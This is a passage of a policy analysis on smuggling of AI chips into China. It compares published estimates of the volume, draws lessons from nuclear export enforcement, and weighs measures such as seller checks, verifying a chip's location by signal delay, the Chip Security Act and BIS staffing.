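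Prices give a rough idea of scarcity. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, so supply was probably ample. By July 2026, black-market prices had doubled within months, according to a Financial Times report cited in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The increase could mean fewer chips were arriving or more people wanted them.

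Researchers can also look for the data centres that use the chips. Quartz reports that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. The plans show demand, but the firms may not have obtained the chips.

Physical traces are more reliable but cover very little. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), Bloomberg found a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Shanghai in November 2026 because a company had pledged it as collateral for a $14 million loan. Reporters traced the serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which says it obeys export law. The rack holds 72 chips, and it is not known whether anyone had a licence to send it to Shanghai.

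### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist published their estimate in June 2025 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They concluded that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown from a range the researchers find plausible and calculates the total.

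Most of their simulated smuggling goes through small vendors. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Multiplying the geometric middle of each range gives a result close to their median:

75 vendors × 1,565 chips a year ≈ 118,000 chips

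Sales per vendor matter much more than the number of vendors. News reports suggested that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, and at that rate 75 vendors would have sold 15,000. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and had probably missed some large smugglers. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few big orders.

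The researchers also considered cloud companies that buy chips openly and send some of them on to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. They gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using both small vendors and cloud companies in 2024. One large cloud company could have diverted more chips than all the small vendors together, which helps explain why the top of the range is so high.

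As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be 98,400, which matches the paper's figure of around 100,000. But few sellers gave a number, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same goods. The paper calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". It also acknowledges that it focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties.

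### Epoch AI's estimate to the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published on 29 April, covers two years and measures computing power instead of counting chips. It estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. A chip's H100-equivalent is its speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so 400 older A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents and one B200 counts as more than two.

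Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected cases. It assumed that 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent, although a footnote gives 60 per cent as the upper limit. Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect. The resulting median was about 530,000.

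For the second estimate, Epoch extended the CNAS model of Chinese vendors to 2025 and allowed for larger sales in the months when the United States banned the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. This gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch then averaged random draws from both estimates, which narrowed the range. The lower limit rose to 290,000, from 180,000 and 230,000 in the separate estimates. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Both estimates use some of the same news reports, so the true range is probably wider.

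Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list, or nearly 90 per cent. One Super Micro defendant has since pleaded guilty, but prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 GPUs imported by Megaspeed, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to some 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch based its Megaspeed estimate on the other 50,000. They may be elsewhere in Southeast Asia, so Epoch assumed that anywhere from none to all of them had gone to China.

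A direct comparison of 140,000 with 660,000 would therefore be misleading. The CNAS figure is a number of chips for one year, while Epoch's is an amount of computing power for two. Epoch reran the CNAS model to compare the two (medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets):

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch, 2024 | Epoch, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
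| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is only about a quarter higher in number of chips. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were A100s. Most of Epoch's total comes from 2025, when smugglers began selling large numbers of B200s.

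### From dollars to chips

Court papers usually give a value in dollars, so a reader who wants a number of chips has to convert it. In the Lui case, the indictment describes one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. If the whole $300 million bought servers at that price, with eight chips each, the calculation is:

$7,600,000 ÷ 27 ≈ $281,000 a server

$300,000,000 ÷ $281,000 ≈ 1,070 servers

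1,070 × 8 ≈ 8,500 chips

The estimate of 8,500 chips assumes that one order was typical, that every server reached China, and that every chip was an H100. The Justice Department says that some were A100s. If half were, the total would be about 5,600 H100-equivalents. But A100 servers were probably cheaper, so the same money would have bought more of them.

The $300 million may also be what Chinese buyers paid, and Epoch thinks smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That markup would reduce the count to between 4,300 and 5,700. The $176 million that Kovar says Earthmade received from two Malaysian shipping companies would buy about 5,000 chips at the price in the indictment.

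Even 8,500 H100s would be only 1.3 per cent of Epoch's median of 660,000. Lui's case became public five months after Epoch's report and is not on its list, so it is an example of the undetected smuggling that Epoch had to guess at. But one more case is weak evidence of how much remains undiscovered.

Epoch's list is also sensitive to the price used to convert dollars into chips. Epoch counts the US$390 million in the original Singapore charges as about 15,600 H100s, or $25,000 each. At the Earthmade price of about $35,000 a chip, the money would have bought roughly 11,000. Epoch was more cautious with Hao Global, counting only the 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, although Alan Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000.

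### Larger claims and Nvidia's reply

Press estimates of value have grown quickly. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips had reached China since April, which Epoch converts into about 24,000 chips. In November 2026 The Information published allegations that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, had helped to move about 240,000 GPUs worth up to $7.5 billion to China, according to DonanımHaber's *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir*. No court has tested these allegations. Bloomberg counted 136,000 GPUs imported by Megaspeed, so other companies would have had to supply many of the 240,000.

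SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the same month that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing it by the power of each chip alone. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole servers, at about 10 kilowatts for eight H100s, the total would be 1.2 million H100s. That is within Epoch's range, although SemiAnalysis may cover a longer period. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes an estimate of about two million smuggled chips to Epoch. This is nearly twice the upper limit in Epoch's April report, so its source needs to be explained before it can replace the published figure.

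Nvidia's public objections mostly concern the usefulness of smuggled chips. After Lui's arrest, the company called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit. It had earlier said that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". Without repairs or technical support, smuggled servers may well deliver less computing than their rated speed implies, and figures in H100-equivalents don't reflect that loss. But this doesn't show that few chips get through, and customers who pay more than $100 million for an order presumably expect to use it.

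### The share of China's computing

Grunewald and Fist compared smuggled chips with the other AI computing power China acquired in 2024, mainly Huawei's chips and legally imported H20s. They estimated that smuggling supplied 1 to 40 per cent of new capacity for training models, with a median of 10 per cent, and 1 to 30 per cent of new capacity for running them, with a median of 6 per cent. The share is higher for training because the H20 has fast memory but is slow at arithmetic, which makes it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

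Epoch AI puts its median at about a third of all the computing power China had at the end of 2025. It says that 300,000 H100-equivalents would equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which puts those sources at roughly 1.2 million. Legal H20 imports account for only about 220,000 of that. The table uses the 1.2 million figure to calculate the share of smuggled chips, first among chips in China and then with rented capacity abroad included:

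| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of chips in China | With 670,000 rented | With 9 million rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 13% | 3% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 26% | 6% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 46% | 14% |

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives the two rental figures as lower and upper bounds, and its author knows of no cloud company that shares the true number with the public or the US government. The upper bound is nearly half of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, so actual use is almost certainly far lower. Fernholz reports that a former OpenAI researcher found signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in published models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Chinese companies can also train models on rented chips, so these signs do not establish whether the chips were in China or Malaysia.

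The size of China's legal and domestic supply is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from all sources, including Western cloud services. Epoch's median would be about a quarter of that. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated 2.8 million from the computing that Chinese users need. The agreement between the two totals is only limited support for them, because the second calculation assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. Across the analyst's full range of 10 to 30 per cent, the same method gives 1.9 to 5.6 million.

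These shares describe the end of 2025, before Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China in 2026. For 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumed that smugglers would take 4 per cent of planned American chip production, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión. The number appears to be in B300-equivalents, since the think tank puts American production at 6.89 million of those, according to the Hudson Institute. It expects Huawei, China's largest domestic chip supplier, to make only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents that year, so on its figures China would get more computing power from smugglers than from Huawei. But the 4 per cent is an assumption, and it does not independently support the CNAS estimate, because Fist also works at the Institute for Progress.

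## Which enforcement lessons carry over to chips

Chip brokers use many of the same methods as Khan's suppliers, including false end users, front companies and transshipment. But the goods, the buyers and the law are different, and this affects which of the older enforcement methods still work.

| | Centrifuge parts | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | About a hundred kinds of part per machine, many with ordinary uses | One finished product, usually sold in servers |
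| Makers | Many engineering firms, in 13 countries for Libya's main order | One dominant designer, one main manufacturer, a few large server builders |
| Buyer | Secret state programmes | Mostly companies, some with military links |
| Legal norm | A treaty, supplier lists and a UN resolution | Mainly American law |
| Transport | Often by sea, in containers | Often by air, in small consignments |
| Quantity needed | Thousands of complete machines | A few servers for research, tens of thousands of chips for the largest models |
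| Useful life | Many years | A few years before newer chips overtake them |
| Later service | Spare parts and skilled engineers | Repairs and support, which Nvidia refuses for restricted chips |

A chip buyer who loses a tenth of his orders still gets nine-tenths of the computing power, so enforcement has to stop a large share of the trade to matter. But enforcement is easier in one way, because it's clear what the chips are for.

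### Sellers who check their customers

Sellers often see suspicious orders before officials do. With PerkinElmer's help, American agents followed disabled spark gaps to Pakistan, and the sale of 600 servers ended because a chipmaker looked for the supposed Thai customer and could not find it.

Such checks should be more effective for chips than they were for centrifuge parts because of how the chip market is structured. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders, or through a few large distributors, and only then spread among many small resellers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* repeats a Financial Times report that Nvidia cut its list of authorised clients by more than half. Nvidia had reportedly sent staff to data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users.

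Sellers have a financial reason to ignore warning signs, because acting on them can mean losing the sale. Van Doorne's managers were convinced that their steel tubes were for centrifuges and shipped them anyway. At MKS the sales staff lied, and prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro of helping to deceive the company's auditors. American law also limits a company's responsibility after resale. Nvidia is liable for what a reseller does only if Nvidia has "knowledge" of the diversion, although it may not deliberately avoid finding out.

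Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". BIS had already stopped one of Alan Hsu's shipments in Atlanta that February. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) later questioned the accuracy of the company's statements about diversion. On 30 November 2026, days before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia promised to check customers' sites after delivery and created a chief compliance officer post, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

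Fines can change a seller's incentives. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS's monetary penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also cited a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. That settlement is large, but it is only about a tenth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026.

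Seller checks are still the most useful lesson from the nuclear cases, provided that the checkers do not depend on the sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest outside auditors accredited by BIS, a system that does not yet exist. Paying informants would also get around the seller's incentives. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal to urge BIS to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Anonymous tips were decisive in the Karni investigation and started the Singapore fraud case.

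### Unlisted goods and domestic sales

Catch-all controls addressed orders like Pakistan's for inverters and steel tubes, which no control list covered. They are less necessary for chips, because BIS defines controlled chips by performance and the H100 is on the list.

Buyers can still make better use of weaker products, much as Pakistan finished preforms at home. Nvidia's software blocks direct communication between its consumer graphics cards, which makes them less useful in groups. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that a startup released drivers in 2024 that removed the block on one model, the RTX 4090. The Earthmade indictment covers RTX 4090 and 5090 cards as well as data-centre chips, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026).

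Sales inside the United States are a larger gap. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wants enforcement to begin at "the factory floor rather than the airport gate". In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, he calls for a law that would make sellers examine their customers more closely before goods reach customs.

A customer who lies to the seller can also lie on another form, as Hsu probably would have done. British officials also worried in 1978 about the work of checking inverter sales, but AI servers are far less common than inverters. A rule for orders above $5 million, for example, would affect few honest buyers, and it could require the address of the data centre and proof of its power supply. It would have covered Hsu's first order, which was worth $10.8 million. Smugglers would then split their orders to stay under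 the threshold, so sellers would have to report orders to a shared register. No nuclear supplier tried anything like this, but it would deal with the American shell companies better than a catch-all control would.

### Law in transit states

Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act more than six years after the seizure of the BBC China. In 2025, it began requiring permits for American AI chips only about four months after opening an inquiry into Nvidia servers. A transit state can evidently act quickly when its own access to a product is at risk.

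A transit law gives the local police an offence to investigate, but several of Khan's suppliers came from Germany and Switzerland, which had export laws. No treaty obliges Singapore to enforce the American rules. Brokers can also move to a country that BIS's rule of November 2026 does not cover.

Transit laws are therefore worth having, but governments will need a different reason to enforce them. Resolution 1540 obliges states to act, whereas under the chip rules their incentive is continued access to chips. That incentive works only as long as Washington is willing to withhold chips from a friendly government that does nothing to enforce its transit laws.

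### Early seizure or long surveillance

The American and British agencies that watched Khan's network gathered enough evidence to confront Pakistan's president, but Libya received weapon-design documents in the meantime. Letting a shipment of AI servers through to find the buyer is more reasonable, because a server contains nothing as dangerous to copy as a weapon design.

Chips can be smuggled and put to use quickly, which is an argument against waiting to learn more before acting. Libya's centrifuge parts were still in unopened boxes a year after they began arriving in quantity, whereas a smuggled server can be running within days. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks. An agency that waits six months may be too late to stop most of the shipments.

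Many delays in chip cases do not seem to have been deliberate. Kessler said BIS's enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce agents spent months investigating suspected smuggling until Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and the Justice Department then took over, according to a New York Times report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

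Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, argues that intelligence reaches BIS too late and in separate pieces. A former intelligence officer, he proposes lending BIS about ten analysts and other specialists from agencies such as the CIA. They would trace shell companies continuously and pass declassified warnings to exporters and allies. He accepts that companies may tell BIS less if they suspect intelligence agencies will see it, and suggests keeping company information separate from intelligence. The Khan case supports his proposal, since intelligence agencies knew about the factory and the customer long before any customs officer did.

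Agents should usually seize smuggled chips first and then watch who tries to recover them, as they did in New Jersey. If Nvidia agreed to disable a few chips, as PerkinElmer disabled its spark gaps, agents could instead let a shipment continue to the buyer.

### Suspects whom no court can reach

Asher Karni, Qiang Hu and Sihai Cheng appeared before American judges because they had left the countries where they did business, while Li Fangwei stayed in China and never appeared before one.

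People in the chip trade are easier to arrest because many of its early steps take place in the United States. Hsu, Wally Liaw and Greg Lui all lived or worked there. Chinese buyers remain beyond the reach of US arrest and usually break no Chinese law by owning the chips. BIS can fine a foreign reseller without arresting anyone, but it needs assets to collect from. Seizing dollars from the American accounts of foreign banks, which cost Li nearly $7 million, could also work against chip buyers if prosecutors can trace their payments.

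An indictment of someone in China serves mostly to warn banks and suppliers. Arresting brokers elsewhere does more to disrupt smuggling, although new brokers can replace them as long as the profit is high.

### Interdiction without a treaty

The PSI and Resolution 1540 can't simply be extended to chips. Both cover only weapons of mass destruction and related goods, which do not include an H200 in a commercial data centre. China is outside the PSI and can veto any Security Council resolution that would cover chips.

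Officials also have little time to intercept a shipment of chips. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the 27 servers in the Earthmade order weighed about 3.5 tonnes and could have travelled in the hold of one airliner. Officials had nearly two weeks to arrange for the BBC China to be diverted to Taranto, but a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen takes about four hours, and no government is likely to force down a cargo plane to seize servers.

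In the chip cases, authorities seized the goods on land, before export. The PSI's best-documented later successes similarly involved refused licences and port inspections. An equivalent of the PSI for chips could rest on ordinary customs law, because describing goods falsely is an offence in most countries, whatever their governments think of American policy. Customs services could also compare individual declarations, which might explain the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for the server trade. But a customs officer has no reason to stop a shipment if the exporter truthfully names China as the destination and local law allows the sale.

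Licence conditions can fill part of this gap. Under the PSI's ship-boarding agreements, flag states accepted a search procedure before any particular ship was under suspicion. A licence can likewise require a buyer to agree to inspections in advance, and a buyer who refuses one risks losing later deliveries. The American programme for approved data centres, which BIS calls validated end users, already requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Their governments may also have to give security assurances and help with on-site reviews, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, on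 condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

Interdiction at sea is almost useless against chips. Inspections that the buyer has accepted in advance, together with customs checks at the airport, come closest to replacing it. But licence conditions bind only buyers who apply for a licence, and they are weakest in China, where, as Tang and Tran point out, the United States has little leverage.

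### Serial numbers and return requests

An inspector usually cannot tell from a centrifuge casing who first bought it. An AI chip has a serial number and a secret attestation key, which is harder to remove than the serial numbers on MKS's pressure transducers were.

In a serial-number audit, an inspector picks machines at random and checks their numbers against an inventory. BIS does not require most foreign buyers to keep one. An auditor can do this more cheaply by live video, asking staff to walk to a particular rack or hold up a code, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company could replace the camera feed with AI-generated video. They also note that the IAEA, which relied on inspecting individual facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. Similarly, a perfect inventory of one warehouse would not reveal a second one that the buyer had not disclosed.

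With random return requests, BIS would choose serial numbers from a central register and tell the owners to send those chips to an American embassy or another approved office within 24 to 48 hours. If the register listed 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them were in China, a random request for 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

The burden on honest owners would be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year, or 450 in a fleet of 100,000. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. The deadline is also less strict than it looks, since a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. Requiring owners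 to use an established shipping company would make this harder. The larger difficulty is that the register does not exist, and creating it would require resellers abroad to cooperate.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A delay check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with its secret key, so another chip cannot answer for it. Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server, and its answer arrives after 8 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second and have to go there and back:

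200,000 km/s × 0.008 s ÷ 2 = 800 km

If a signal travels from Kuala Lumpur to the chip and back over optical fibre in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would allow a distance of only 1,200 kilometres in 8 milliseconds.

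A slow answer may mean that the chip is far away or just that network traffic delayed it, so the checker has to allow for some delay. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that each extra millisecond allowed lets a smuggled chip be about 100 kilometres of cable farther away. This is tolerable in Malaysia but a serious problem in Taiwan, because Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is only about 250 kilometres from Taipei, a difference of 2.5 milliseconds. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip package to make the timing more regular. In their simulations, legitimate answers still varied by 2.6 milliseconds, so a chip in Fuzhou might pass for one in Taipei. An attacker who took control of a landmark server could also falsify the measurements.

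The check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so a smuggler can divert a crated server between the factory and the data centre without triggering a suspicious response. Inspectors could treat a prolonged lack of response as a warning. In the Super Micro case, the servers supposedly kept in the buyer's warehouses would have gone months without responding, giving inspectors a reason to visit well before the alleged replicas were in place. BIS would need to set a deadline for a chip's first response, and a smuggled chip that never responded would still work.

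Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips, and the company now requires some foreign cloud providers to use it. Rajaraman and colleagues object that the data centre's operator runs the reporting software and can switch it off. The new requirement gives the operator a reason to leave it on, but it won't deter a front company that plans to disappear after delivery.

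### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks for exported AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

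The law's effect would depend on which checks Commerce accepts. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn company declarations, and signals from the chip. A sworn declaration is little better than an end-user statement, which false buyers have been signing since Khan's time.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

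Support for the bill grew in November, when Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered her a Chinese asset. Beijing denies this. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate had by then included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

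Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to keep the measure in the final text of the defence act, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on that text, but it has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

The bill would help locate chips but not disable them. Nvidia opposes remote "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. Nvidia's objection would be stronger against that proposal, because a faulty licence check could shut down a legitimate data centre, whereas a faulty location check produces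 a false report.

### BIS's staff and budget

All of these methods create work for BIS. According to Kessler, its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year to cover every kind of controlled export to every destination. Only 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth about twenty times the unit's budget.

The House Appropriations Committee puts the entire 2026 budget of BIS at $235 million. GAO found that the agency's funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, while funded positions rose by about 45%, from 403 to 585.

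For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress to give BIS $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The enforcement unit would get $301 million and 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave BIS short of resources, so they prefer checks that companies or outside auditors can carry out.

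Money is only part of the difficulty. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports high staff turnover and slower processing of licence applications. The rule of November 2026 will add to the workload. Chung also points to a conflict inside the Commerce Department that more inspectors would not resolve, because the department has to promote American exports as well as restrict them.

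### Whether leaky controls are worth having

Some critics think chip controls would fail even if BIS had all the staff it wanted. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues cited the example of Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent had trained on Nvidia's H20, a chip that was legal to export to China at the time. Tencent split the model into specialised parts and used shorter numbers, which chips can process faster. Gupta and colleagues argued that such methods reduce the hardware a developer needs, so each new limit on chips soon loses its effect.

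Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) extends the argument, saying that better algorithms and the spread of AI through the economy now matter more than having the best chips. It cites the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and proposes also limiting cloud access and the use of finished models.

The Tencent example is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is less than a sixth of the H100's. Tencent's success shows that engineers can do a lot with a slow chip, but they could presumably do more with a fast one. American companies can also use efficient methods, and they have more chips to use them on. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. If chips had stopped mattering, Chinese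 buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers up to twice the normal price.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that imperfect enforcement is useful if it makes evasion more expensive. The American campaign against Pakistan's enrichment programme similarly aimed only to delay it. Delay does more damage to a chip buyer than to a bomb builder, because a chip that arrives two years late has lost much of its advantage to newer ones, while a bomb is still useful if it is built five years late. A chip buyer who pays double also gets only half as much computing for the money.

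The reply fails for users who need few chips. A military institute can do useful work with a few dozen servers, and no realistic level of enforcement will stop every shipment of that size. The reply is most convincing for the largest models, which need tens of thousands of chips in one place.

Licensing policy can matter more than smuggling. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then. The approved total exceeds Epoch AI's median estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents for all smuggling through the end of 2025, although some of the approved chips may be weaker than an H100. Raising smugglers' costs would achieve little if their customers could legally buy similar chips in such numbers.
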